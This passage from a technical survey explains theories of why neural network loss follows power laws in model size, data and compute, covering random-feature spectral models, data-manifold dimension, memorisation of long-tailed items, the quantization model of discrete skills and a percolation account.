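Both parts of the measured curve follow from this. When N is less than D, the loss falls as N^-α. Once N exceeds D, n stays at D however large the network becomes, so the loss levels off at D^-α/α.

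The argument doesn't explain the data's own power law. It also overestimates how well the model learns, because random features don't isolate the strongest components and a model may learn a component only partly. The full solution is needed to show that neither effect changes the exponent.

### Spectra of images and text

Maloney and colleagues measured the spectra of two natural datasets, CIFAR-10 and WikiText. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. WikiText is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and they used GPT-2's embeddings to turn each of its tokens into 768 numbers. In both datasets, the eigenvalues follow a power law from about the tenth onwards and then drop sharply towards zero. This range is fairly short, since the rank increases from the tenth eigenvalue to the last by only about two and a half factors of ten for the images and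 fewer than two for the text.

The position of the plunge depends on the size of the dataset. D examples can vary in at most D directions, so their covariance matrix has at most D nonzero eigenvalues. Adding examples extends the power law until D reaches the number of input dimensions. Using more of the pixels in each image also extends it.

Neither spectrum has a gap, so principal component analysis, a common way of compressing data, has no natural place to stop. The method works best when a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, because an analyst can then keep those directions and discard the others as noise. In these datasets, each further direction captures a little more of the variance.

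The exponent of the spectrum is harder to determine than its power-law shape. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) fitted an exponent of 1.29 to the first 100 eigenvalues of CIFAR-10, and 1.35 to the 11th through the 200th. These fits put α at 0.29 or 0.35. If the loss falls as D^-α, halving the loss takes about eleven times as much data when α is 0.29 and seven times as much when it is 0.35.

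### How nonlinear features lengthen the spectrum

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, but the covariance matrix of their pixels has only 3,072 eigenvalues. If the spectrum of the raw pixels fully explained the scaling law, examples beyond the first 3,072 would add almost nothing.

A linear transformation of the pixels does not extend the power law. If a model computes 10,000 features, each a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values, at least 6,928 of them are redundant, and the additional eigenvalues are all zero. Maloney and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10. When they then passed each weighted sum through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, the power law continued past the 3,072nd eigenvalue, and its length depended on the smaller of N and D.

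*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) explains where the extra directions come from. It studies kernel regression, which amounts to linear regression on a very large, fixed set of nonlinear features. When the data roughly follow a bell curve, the directions of variation among those features are polynomials in the original components. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the eigenvalues of the components it combines, times a constant that depends on its degree. For example, if two components have variances of 0.1 and 0.01, their product gives a new direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001 times the constant for degree two. There are about 4.7 million ways to pair 3,072 components, counting squares, so there are very many weak directions.

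The extended spectrum also needs to keep its slope. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, worked out how the spectrum of a polynomial kernel inherits the decay of the data. Paquette and colleagues proved a similar result for a finite number of random features. If the nonlinear function is a polynomial of degree p, then for nearly all j, the j-th eigenvalue is proportional, within constant bounds, to

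(log^(p−1)(j+1) / j)^(1+α)

The spectrum of the features follows a power law with the same exponent as the spectrum of the data, apart from a logarithmic factor. With v input components, this power law can extend to almost v^p features.

In practice, though, the logarithm flattens the curve over any range that one is likely to measure. With simulated data whose exponent was 1.31, Paquette and colleagues fitted exponents between 1.06 and 1.17 after applying a quadratic or cubic function, which lowers α from 0.31 to between 0.06 and 0.17. The theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, but in their experiments a random ReLU layer flattened the fitted slope by a similar amount. Maloney and colleagues had noticed a slight flattening after a ReLU and pointed out that it would slow the improvement in the loss.

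They also conjectured that better network designs preserve the power law better, but the evidence is mixed. Paquette and colleagues measured the exponent at the last layer of three trained image networks. It was 1.40 for a residual network, 1.46 for a simpler convolutional network and 1.53 for a plain network without convolutions, compared with 1.35 for the images themselves. The residual network stayed closest to the data, which fits the conjecture. But a steeper spectrum doesn't mean better performance, since the plain network had the steepest spectrum and plain networks are much worse at classifying photographs.

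### A model simple enough to solve

Random nonlinear features are hard to average over, so Maloney and colleagues replaced the nonlinear step with a linear one. They start with more directions than either N or D and give the model random linear combinations of them. The features still have a power-law spectrum, whose length is the smaller of N and D.

Each example consists of M independent numbers x_1, …, x_M, where M is the latent dimension. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on zero, and the variance of x_i is i^-(1+α). The label, which is the number to predict, is a weighted sum of all M of them:

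y = Σ_i w_i x_i

The weights w_i are random, with mean zero and variance 1/M. Because the label depends on every component, a larger model always has more to learn. Maloney and colleagues consider this necessary to imitate a language model's task.

The model has no direct access to the x_i. It receives N features φ_j, each a random combination of them, and its prediction z is a weighted sum of the features:

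φ_j = Σ_i u_ji x_i

z = Σ_j θ_j φ_j

Ridge regression then chooses the values of θ_j that minimise

½ Σ (z − y)² + ½ γ Σ_j θ_j²

The first sum runs over the D training examples. The second term penalises large weights, with a strength γ, and so discourages the model from fitting accidents of the training set. If Φ is the table of features, with N rows and D columns, and Y is the row of labels, the best weights are

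θ = Y Φᵀ (ΦΦᵀ + γI)^-1

where I is the identity matrix. The loss is half the squared error of these weights on new examples.

What remains is to average the loss over the random data, labels and features. The average over the w_i is easy because they enter the loss only as squares. The data and the feature weights are harder, since both sit inside the matrix inverse. Maloney and colleagues expand the inverse as a series in 1/γ, average it term by term, and add up the terms that dominate when N and D are large. When they remove the penalty and N is smaller than D, the result is

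L = (1/2M) · Δ/(1 − N/D)

where Δ is the solution of

Σ_i λ_i/(Δ + Nλ_i) = 1

and λ_i is the variance of component i. If D is smaller than N, the two trade places. So far nothing depends on a power law, and the formula holds for any spectrum as long as N and D are below M.

### Why a power law comes out

The equation for Δ says more than it seems to. Let n again be the smaller of N and D, and multiply both sides by n:

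Σ_i nλ_i/(Δ + nλ_i) = n

Each term lies between 0 and 1 and is the average fraction of component i that the model captures. The fractions add up to n, so n features capture the equivalent of n whole components, spread over many more than n. The variance that the model misses is the sum of λ_i·Δ/(Δ + nλ_i), which equals Δ by the original equation. So Δ is the exact version of the tail in the short argument.

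Now let λ_i be i^-(1+α) and try the solution Δ = k·n^-α, with k a constant. The captured fraction of component i becomes

1/(1 + k(i/n)^(1+α))

This depends only on the ratio i/n. If n doubles, the model captures component 2,000 exactly as well as it captured component 1,000 before. The same profile stretches along the spectrum as the model grows, and the missed variance shrinks by the same factor at every doubling, which is what a power law means. The requirement that the fractions add up to n gives the constant:

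k = [(π/(1+α)) / sin(π/(1+α))]^(1+α)

For α = 0.5, k is about 3.76. A model with n = 1,000 captures 89 per cent of component 100, 21 per cent of component 1,000 and 0.8 per cent of component 10,000. The constant was 1/α, or 2, in the short argument, which assumed a sharp cutoff at n. The gradual cutoff therefore nearly doubles the loss but doesn't change the exponent.

### The best penalty, and what scaling buys

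Without a penalty, the factor 1/(1 − N/D) doubles the loss when N is half of D, multiplies it by ten when N is 90 per cent of D, and makes it infinite when N equals D. At that point the model has just enough weights to reproduce every training label, but only by using very large weights. As N grows, the loss falls, rises to a peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent.

A well-chosen γ removes the peak. When Maloney and colleagues simulated the model with the best γ for each N and D, the loss followed

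L(N,D) = L_0 (1/N + 1/D)^α

as long as M was far larger than both. They took the constant L_0 from the solution without a penalty, but they fitted the form of the equation to the simulations and did not derive it. Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, later solved the model for every value of γ and found that the formula is only roughly right. The true loss includes a correction that depends on the ratio of N to D. It disappears when α = 1, or when one resource far exceeds the other.

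The table gives both versions for α = 0.5 and L_0 = 1.

| Features N | Examples D | Loss, fitted formula | Loss with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01414 | 0.01548 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.01005 | 0.01010 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.00141 | 0.00155 |

A hundredfold increase in data alone reduces the loss by about a third, and even unlimited data would lower it only to 0.01. A hundredfold increase in both N and D reduces the loss by a factor of ten. The correction is largest when N and D are equal, where it adds 9.5 per cent. That is a small error for a theory of this kind, and it leaves the power law intact when N and D grow together.

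The loss doesn't change if N and D trade places. The feature matrix is the product of a random weight matrix and a random data matrix, and the calculation treats the two alike. Zhang traces this symmetry, which physicists call a duality, through every step of the solution. The symmetry forces α_N and α_D to be equal and implies that N and D should grow in proportion. It holds only if the labels have no random errors. Kaplan and colleagues reported unequal exponents, and if those turned out to be correct after all, the model would need changing.

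### Simpler models that fail

Maloney and colleagues solved two simpler models for comparison. Both omit the latent space and apply linear regression directly to data with N components, all of which contribute to the label.

In the first, every component has the same variance. With error-free labels, the loss is proportional to 1 − D/N until D reaches N, and zero after that. Each new example reveals one more component of the same size, so the loss falls in a straight line on a plot with linear axes.

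Giving the components a power-law spectrum restores half of the pattern, since the loss now falls as D^-α while D is much smaller than N. But the loss doesn't plateau, because once D passes N the model has learned everything except the random errors in the labels. Enlarging the model doesn't help either, because N is both the size of the model and the number of components in the task, so the task gets harder as the model grows. When the labels contain errors and N is much smaller than D, the loss rises in proportion to N.

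The full model avoids this by keeping N separate from M. The task stays the same while the model grows.

### Beyond the latent dimension

For values of N and D near M, where the scaling law starts to fail, Maloney and colleagues give a corrected formula, which fits their simulations closely:

L(N,D) = L_0 [(1/N + 1/D)^α − (1/M)^α]

They also simulated what happens at the limit. With M = 1,000, more than 1,000 features and error-free labels, the loss dropped abruptly to zero as D approached 1,000. When the labels contained random errors, the loss instead fell as 1/D once N and D had both passed M, whatever the value of α. For a language model with an exponent near 0.1, the loss would then fall much faster than the original power law predicts.

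They propose fitting the corrected formula to real language models to measure M. The formula implies that the deviation starts very early when α is small. With α = 0.1 and unlimited features, the M term already amounts to a tenth of the loss when D is one ten-billionth of M, so a curve that stays straight to within 10 per cent would require M to be at least ten billion times the largest D. The unpredictability of real text also adds a constant to the loss, while the M term subtracts one, so the two could partly cancel and a fit might not be able to separate them.

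M is also unrelated to the "intrinsic dimension" used in theories that treat data as points on a smooth surface. In the simulations, the intrinsic dimension varied with α but not with M.

### The test that the model failed

Maloney and colleagues had used the latent space as a stand-in for nonlinear features, so they checked whether the substitution works. They reduced each synthetic example from 20,000 latent components to 784 random combinations of them, which they treated like the pixels of an image. They then passed the 784 inputs through a random ReLU layer with 20,000 features and trained a linear model on the result. For comparison, they did the same with the 7s and 9s from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that also have 784 pixels.

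In separate measurements on the synthetic data and MNIST, the ReLU extended the spectrum's power law well past 784 in both cases. But the loss on the synthetic data stalled once D passed 784, although the model had 20,000 features, while the loss on MNIST kept falling until there were no more images to add, at about 12,000.

Their explanation is that the reduction to 784 inputs destroyed information. The label depends on all 20,000 latent components, and 784 combinations of them can't preserve everything they contribute to it. The ReLU creates new directions of variation, but there is no reason for these to line up with the missing components.

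When the inputs and label are jointly Gaussian, the part of the label that no weighted sum of the inputs can predict is statistically independent of the inputs. No nonlinear function of the 784 numbers could therefore have predicted it, however many features the layer had. The pixels of a handwritten digit, by contrast, contain nearly everything needed to tell a 7 from a 9. The label depends on them nonlinearly, so products and thresholds of pixels help predict it.

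This is a serious problem for the model, because the latent space was meant to imitate what nonlinear features do for real data. It does imitate their effect on the spectrum, but the spectrum measures only how much variation lies in each direction. The loss also depends on how much of the answer lies in each direction.

Karkada and colleagues include that second ingredient. They describe a dataset by its covariance matrix and the coefficients obtained by writing the labels as a sum of polynomials in the data's components. They use only these to predict the test loss of kernel regression on several collections of real images, including photographs from ImageNet and house numbers from SVHN. The predictions match the actual loss, including constants, which is a much harder test than matching a slope.

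The method breaks down when the kernel responds to very fine differences between inputs. It works less well on simple datasets such as MNIST, whose pixel values are further from a Gaussian distribution. It also needs the labels, so it can't predict a scaling exponent from images alone. Still, it is the best evidence that a spectral theory can describe learning on real data, at least when the features are fixed.

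### Training time and computing power

The model of Maloney and colleagues lacks a scaling law for computing power. To obtain one, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) train a similar random feature model by gradient descent and follow the loss over time in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*. They also use separate exponents for the two quantities that the failed test showed to be different. The variance of component i falls as i^-b, and its contribution to the label falls as i^-a. The model of Maloney and colleagues is the special case in which a and b both equal 1 + α.

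Gradient descent learns strong components first. The time it needs for component i is inversely proportional to the component's variance, so it grows as i^b. After a time t, the model has learned roughly the first t^(1/b) components. The tail that remains is a sum of terms i^-a, which gives

- L ∝ t^-(a−1)/b when time is the bottleneck
- L ∝ N^-(a−1) when model size is the bottleneck
- L ∝ D^-(a−1) when data are the bottleneck

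(Very easy tasks, in which a exceeds 2b + 1, have different exponents for N and D.) The spectrum of the data affects only the first line. With enough training time, the final loss depends on how the task is spread over the components, regardless of their variances.

Computing power C is proportional to N times t, since every step updates every weight. For a given C, the loss is lowest when the first two bottlenecks are equal, which requires t to grow as N^b. C then grows as N^(1+b), and the loss falls as C^(−(a−1)/(1+b)). When a and b are both 1.5, as in the worked example with α = 0.5, the loss falls as C^(−0.2). With a hundred times more computing power, the best choice is then about 6 times as many features and 16 times as many training steps, which reduces the loss to 40 per cent of its previous value. Bordelon and colleagues point to a similar tendency for training steps to grow faster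 than model size, which is slight in language models and larger in simple vision networks.

The model also explains why a developer can't replace one large network with many small ones. Averaging the predictions of several small networks cancels the random differences between them but does not recover the components that all of them are too small to learn.

This family of models is still growing. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (2026) continues the study of training over time. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch, 2026) applies random features to a simple language task, predicting each token from the one before it. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) compares training algorithms using the framework of Maloney and colleagues with ReLU features. Fixed features help here because any difference in scaling must come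 from the algorithm.

Bordelon and colleagues tested their predictions on residual networks that classified small images as showing animate or inanimate objects. Before training, they measured the spectrum of each network's features and how much of the task the leading components accounted for. The spectrum gave b of about 2.0. The unexplained part of the task fell as the number of components to the power −0.15, so a was about 1.15. With these values, the theory predicts an exponent of 0.15/3, or 0.05, for computing power. Networks trained with their features held fixed matched this prediction closely.

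The result supports the spectral approach but counts against its simplest version. If a equalled b, as Maloney and colleagues assume, a spectrum with b = 2.0 would imply that the loss falls as 1/N. Taking the task into account gives an exponent of 0.15 instead. Language may show a similar gap. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* cites word-embedding spectra with α between 0.8 and 1.2, roughly ten times the loss exponents that Kaplan and colleagues measured. A spectral theory of language models would therefore need measurements of the task as well as the data. It would also have to allow for changing features, because the same residual networks improved faster than predicted once their features could change.

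## The view that scaling laws come from smooth surfaces or discrete skills in the data

The spectral view leaves open what the data are made of, but two other accounts are more concrete. In the first, data lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface, and a larger network or dataset covers that surface more finely. In the second, knowledge comes in separate pieces, and a network learns the most frequently used ones first. Both accounts lead to power laws, but they differ on what sets the exponent and on whether extra data help as much as extra parameters.

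### Covering a surface

A photograph of a cup on a turntable may contain millions of pixel values, but if the lighting is fixed, the angle alone distinguishes one photograph from another. The photographs form a closed curve in the space of all possible images. The intrinsic dimension d of a dataset is the number of such coordinates needed to tell its examples apart, and it is usually far smaller than the number of input values. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed that a trained network maps its inputs onto a d-dimensional surface, or manifold, and uses extra parameters to divide the surface into smaller regions.

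Suppose that the surface is a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and that the network has to approximate a smooth function on it. It takes N = s^-d small cubes of side s to fill the large one, so s = N^(-1/d). A model that predicts one constant value in each small cube makes errors of about s, because a smooth function changes little over a short distance. Its squared error is about s², or N^(-2/d). A network of ReLUs does better, because it computes a function made of flat pieces, which can match the slope of the target as well as its height. The error is then about s² and the squared error about s⁴, which gives

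L ∝ N^(-4/d)

Cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value has the same exponent, because a small error in the predicted probabilities raises cross-entropy in proportion to the square of the error.

A similar argument works for data. Among D random examples on the d-dimensional surface, about D·r^d lie within a distance r of a new example. The nearest neighbour typically lies where this number is about 1, so its distance is about D^(-1/d). In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), Bahri, Dyer and colleagues proved that the loss falls at least as fast as D^(-1/d) if the target and the network are smooth. They expect the exponent to be 4/d for a network that interpolates linearly between its examples. If d is 10, going from a thousand examples to a million halves the distance between neighbours, from about 0.50 to 0.25, and with an exponent of 4/d the loss falls by a factor of about 16.

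This derivation doesn't assume a power law in the data, which is its main advantage over the spectral account. It also explains why the law can hold over such a wide range of model sizes. Doubling the resolution takes 2^d times as many parameters, so if d is 30, a single doubling takes about a billion times as many. If different architectures learn the same surface from the same data, they should have similar exponents, as Kaplan and colleagues had observed for Transformers and, over much of the range, for LSTMs.

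Strictly, 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent, since a function with special structure is easier to approximate. For example, if the target is the sum of two functions of separate inputs, a network can learn each function in its own block of units, and the harder one then sets the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed this with a sum of a three-input and a six-input function. The measured dimensions added up, but the exponent was roughly what the six-input function alone would give.

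### Measuring the dimension

The theory would be circular if d could only be found from the exponent. Sharma and Kaplan instead estimated d from the activations of a network's last hidden layer. These are the values its units compute for an input, and they define a point in space for each input. The method divides the distance from a point to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In d dimensions, half of the points should have a ratio above 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 for two dimensions, 1.035 for twenty and 1.008 for ninety. The ratios get closer together as d grows, and the method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions.

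Their cleanest test used artificial data. A "teacher" network with random weights computed a function of between 2 and 19 inputs, and "student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate it from unlimited examples. The measured d was almost exactly 4/α_N. When they replaced the squared error with the error raised to the power p, the exponent changed to 2p/d, as the derivation implies. The measured d also matched 4/α_N well for small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10.

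The formula is much harder to test on text. In the small version of GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan found a dimension above 90, whereas equality would require about 53. This is consistent with the lower limit on the exponent but doesn't confirm the formula. They had taken one token from each of 10,000 texts, and when they took all their points from a single passage, the dimension dropped to about 7. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same method on six language models, including the small GPT-2, and reports a peak dimension of only 19 to 22. With d = 20, the exponent should be at least 0.2, well above the measured value. Researchers can't measure d for language in advance until they agree on which tokens to sample.

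*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) applied a theory of this type to language models that use only some of their parameters for each token. It estimated the same constant from model size and from data, and the two estimates did not quite agree. However, the training sets had at most 800,000 tokens, which is very little for a language model.

### Variance-limited and resolution-limited scaling

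Bahri and colleagues distinguish two ways a resource can limit the loss. A model is resolution-limited when it has too few parameters or examples to cover the surface finely, and the exponent then depends on d. It is variance-limited when the resource is plentiful and adding more only averages away the remaining random variation. Either can apply to N or to D, which gives four cases.

The variance-limited cases concern the gap between the loss and its plateau. Suppose a small network would reach a loss of 0.10 with unlimited data, and reaches 0.12 with 10,000 examples. The average gradient over D random examples differs from the true gradient by a random amount whose variance is proportional to 1/D. If training responds smoothly to such differences, the gap of 0.02 also shrinks as 1/D, so 20,000 examples should lower the loss to 0.11. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same 1/D argument to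 choose their joint formula.

For a fixed dataset and a growing network, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/N in a linear model and to 1/width, or roughly N^(-1/2), in a deep network. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents very close to 1 for both data and width across several architectures, datasets and loss functions. This is universality in the physicist's sense, though it arises simply from averaging many independent contributions. It doesn't explain the small exponents of language models.

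*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) corrects one aspect of this classification. Both kinds of scaling are present at once, rather than in separate regimes that a model passes through. If N is 1,000 and D is a million, N is the bottleneck, and raising it lowers the loss with an exponent that depends on the data. Raising D at the same point only shrinks a small remaining gap, which falls as 1/D.

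The geometry of the data surface may also explain the exponent α that the spectral account assumes, at least for models that don't learn features. For such a model, a kernel measures how similar two inputs are. If the kernel can be differentiated t times on a d-dimensional surface, then by a known theorem its n-th eigenvalue falls at least as fast as n^-(1+t/d). Bahri and colleagues expect the eigenvalues of typical kernels to fall no faster than this, which would make α equal to t/d.

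The evidence from real images is mixed. Bahri and colleagues found no clear relation between exponent and dimension for standard image datasets. In their experiments, merging the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a set of labelled photographs, into broader ones left α_D unchanged, whereas adding random noise to the pixels of CIFAR-10 strongly affected the scaling. They take this as a sign that networks mostly learn the surface on which the inputs lie, whatever the task. To predict their exponents, however, Bordelon and colleagues needed to know how the task was spread over the data's components, and merging similar categories may barely change that spread. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025), which studies the variance-limited case, states that it is unclear how such theories carry over to large language models.

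### Memorising a long tail

A smooth surface suits quantities that vary continuously, such as the angle of a cup, but not isolated facts. If the capital of Mongolia is missing from the training data, a network can't work it out by interpolating between other facts.

Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, built the simplest learner he could think of for data of this sort. Each example consists of a single item, such as a word, which determines the correct label. The learner memorises every item it sees and fails on all others. If item i appears with probability p_i, the expected error after D examples is

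E = Σ_i p_i (1 − p_i)^D

because an error requires that item i comes up now and that it never came up before.

Suppose the probabilities follow Zipf's law, the pattern found in word frequencies, so that p_i is proportional to i^-(1+α). The learner has probably seen an item if D·p_i is more than about 1, which holds for ranks up to roughly n = D^(1/(1+α)). The probability of meeting a rarer item is the sum of the power law's tail, which is proportional to n^-α. Substituting n gives an error proportional to D^(-α/(1+α)).

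This exponent is always below 1 and can be arbitrarily small. If the data instead contains only m items, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, as e^(-D/m). If the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D. Hutter also argues that a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters normally has an exponent of 1/2 or 1, so smaller exponents suggest data of unlimited complexity.

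Unlike those of a gas, the relative fluctuations of the model's error grow as D increases, because the remaining error comes from fewer and fewer rare events. A researcher would have to average many runs of the model to get a smooth curve, whereas the measured curves of language models are smooth without averaging.

### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues extended this idea from memorised items to skills, and from data to model size. They wanted to explain how the average loss can fall smoothly when particular abilities reportedly appear suddenly in larger models. They call the pieces of knowledge a model learns quanta, after Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a habit such as continuing a numbered list.

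The model rests on three conjectures. The first is that prediction breaks down into quanta, each of which a network either has or hasn't learned. The second is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns those that reduce it most first. The third is that the frequency with which the k-th quantum is useful follows a power law, p_k ∝ k^-(1+α).

For simplicity, Michaud and colleagues assume that each example depends on one quantum at most, and that every quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the examples that need it. After the first n quanta, the loss above its floor is proportional to the total frequency of the rest:

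L − L_∞ ∝ Σ_(k>n) p_k ∝ n^-α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so α_N = α. For data, they assume that a network needs to see a threshold number τ of relevant examples before it learns a quantum. The last quantum it learns satisfies D·p_n = τ, so n grows as D^(1/(1+α)) and α_D = α/(1+α), as in Hutter's model. A high threshold removes most of the randomness in Hutter's curve.

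If α = 0.5, the exponents are 0.5 for model size and 0.33 for data. To learn twice as many quanta, a network needs twice the parameters but 2.8 times the data, because a quantum at twice the rank is useful 1/2.8 as often. Maloney and colleagues obtained equal exponents from a power law of the same form because each example in their model carries some information about every component. In the quanta model, an example gives information about only one skill, and most examples repeat skills the network already has.

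### A toy task with 500 skills

To check that real training can work this way, Michaud and colleagues designed a task called multitask sparse parity. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 task bits. The active control bit selects a subtask. Each subtask has a fixed set of three task bits, and the network has to predict whether the number of ones among them is odd or even. The network has to learn which three bits matter, and identifying only two of them barely improves its predictions. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4.

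Networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped quickly, but the average loss over all 500 subtasks declined as an approximate power law.

The toy task supports the mechanism better than it supports the formulas for the exponents. Michaud and colleagues expected the loss to fall as the number of training steps to the power −0.29, but measured about −0.45, because rare subtasks took less time to learn than they had assumed. The exponent for data was also well above the predicted α/(1+α) when α was small, which they attribute to stopping training before the network had learned every subtask it could.

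### Why a sum of jumps is smooth

The quantization model assumes that skills arrive suddenly but doesn't derive this from training. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, supply a derivation for the same parity task. They represent the k-th skill as a function g_k, which gives the right answer on subtask k and zero on all others. Their model computes

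f = Σ_k a_k b_k g_k

where the sum runs over the N most frequent skills, and training adjusts a_k and b_k. The strength of a skill is the product a_k·b_k, which should reach 1 if the correct outputs are +1 and −1.

The product stands in for the two layers of a network. When both factors are small, each receives only a weak push, because the gradient for a_k is proportional to b_k and vice versa. As one grows, it speeds up the other. With a small learning rate η and unlimited data, the strength after a training time t is

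R_k(t) = 1/(1 + (1/R_0 − 1) e^(−2η p_k t))

where R_0 is the strength at the start. This is an S-shaped curve. If R_0 is 0.001, a skill needs about as long to creep up to 10 per cent as it then needs to climb from 10 to 90 per cent.

The formula depends on time only through the product p_k·t, so the k-th skill takes k^(1+α) times as long to learn as the first. When α is 0.5, the second skill takes 2.8 times as long as the first, and a chart of the loss would show two separate drops. The 101st skill takes only 1.5 per cent longer than the 100th, so their improvements overlap almost completely. The total loss therefore looks smooth even though each skill improves suddenly.

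Nam and colleagues derive the exponents rigorously, including one for computing power, which they define as N times t. The last column of the table gives the resulting fall in the loss when the given resource is the bottleneck.

| Resource | Exponent | Value for α = 0.5 | Loss after a hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | α | 0.5 | one tenth |
| Examples | α/(1+α) | 0.33 | about a fifth |
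| Training time | α/(1+α) | 0.33 | about a fifth |
| Computing power | α/(2+α) | 0.2 | two fifths |

When the data and the task have the same power law, the spectral model trained by gradient descent has these same exponents, except in the row for examples. Measurements of how the loss depends on model size or training time therefore can't distinguish the two pictures.

The model has its skills built in, whereas a real network has to discover them. Nam and colleagues compensated with one fitted constant for each resource. They trained a two-layer network on a single skill, found that it needed about 800 examples and four hidden units to learn it, and used these values to predict when a network would acquire each of five skills. The predictions were good, though real networks took longer than predicted to perfect a skill once it had appeared, and small networks sometimes learned a rare skill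 in place of a common one. In a Transformer trained on the same task, the skills appeared at times proportional to k^(1+α), as predicted. These results all come from a task designed to consist of independent skills.

### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues also looked for quanta in Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens. They compared the loss on individual tokens across models of different sizes. The loss dropped sharply at a particular size for some tokens, but improved gradually for most. They call the gradual ones polygenic, a term from genetics, meaning that many quanta contribute to the prediction. They admit that a continuous process might be a simpler explanation.

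To find the quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, assuming that predictions with similar gradients use the same internal mechanism. They then clustered tokens with similar gradients. Many clusters made sense. One contained numbers that continued a sequence, but most contained only occurrences of the same token, which the model had predicted for a consistent reason.

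If the clusters are quanta, their sizes should follow the power law p_k. The loss of the Pythia models fell with an exponent α of 0.083, which implies cluster sizes proportional to k^-1.083. The measured slope was −1.24, which agrees with this prediction within the uncertainty of 0.2 or more that Michaud and colleagues reported. But that uncertainty is more than twice as large as α itself, and any α between 0.04 and 0.44 would fit. When they applied the method to the parity task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The result therefore shows little more than that a small language model has a long tail of recognisable behaviours.

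Later work has kept the idea of skills but questioned whether they are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model leaves out how skills build on one another. A model is unlikely to learn long division before subtraction, no matter how often each is useful. The paper also objects that clustering often fails to produce interpretable skills. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes a single S-shaped curve for the whole task, instead of a power law, for one kind of data generated by a hierarchy of rules.

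Even independent skills can compete during training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network on two parity tasks, one ten times as common as the other. The rare task took only about twice as long to learn, not ten times. Adam, the training algorithm, rescales its updates, so the common task dominated the updates until the network had learned it. The network then learned the rare task quickly. This is probably why the quantization model tends to underestimate how fast the loss falls with training steps.

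The evidence for sudden changes has grown. According to *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), Kangaslahti and colleagues split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had hidden. But *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that networks gradually build up useful internal features before their task performance jumps. A skill may therefore look all-or-nothing when measured by task performance even though the network learns it gradually.

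Engineers have also begun to use the model. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why a language model with a more expressive architecture gained more from scale. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies it to the case where developers run out of new text and train on the same text repeatedly, which doesn't add examples of new rare skills. The paper also notes that the separate laws for N and D don't determine a joint law, and it proposes one in which N and D both limit a single quantity, the number of skills learned.

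### Percolation: both pictures from one model

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to explain where a power law of skills could come from, and when a dataset should look like a surface instead. It uses percolation theory, the branch of statistical physics that studies clusters of randomly filled sites on a lattice.

When each site of a very large grid is filled independently with probability p, neighbouring filled sites form clusters. When p is low, all clusters are small. Above a critical value p_c, one cluster spans the entire grid. At p_c, clusters of all sizes exist, and the number with s sites is proportional to s^-τ. The exponent τ depends only on the dimension of the grid and equals 5/2 in six or more dimensions.

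In Brill's model, the grid is the space of possible inputs, and a cluster is a set of inputs that require the same behaviour, such as writing sonnets or choosing chess moves. Within a cluster, the correct output varies smoothly. The model treats the pattern of clusters as random because the input format, whether pixels or tokens, has no built-in relation to the structure of the task. Brill calls this general-purpose learning and accepts that the assumption fails for some datasets, such as tables whose columns an expert has already chosen.

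At the critical point, the probability that a filled site belongs to a cluster of at least s sites falls as s^(-1/2). Brill takes a cluster's rank k to be proportional to this probability, which makes its size proportional to k^-2. Larger clusters matter more for the loss, so the clusters act as quanta with 1 + α = 2, which gives α = 1. Each cluster is also a fractal of dimension 4, which a network has to cover as Sharma and Kaplan describe. The loss on a single cluster falls with an exponent of 2/4 if the model predicts a constant value within each small region, and 4/4 if it fits a linear function there, as a ReLU network does.

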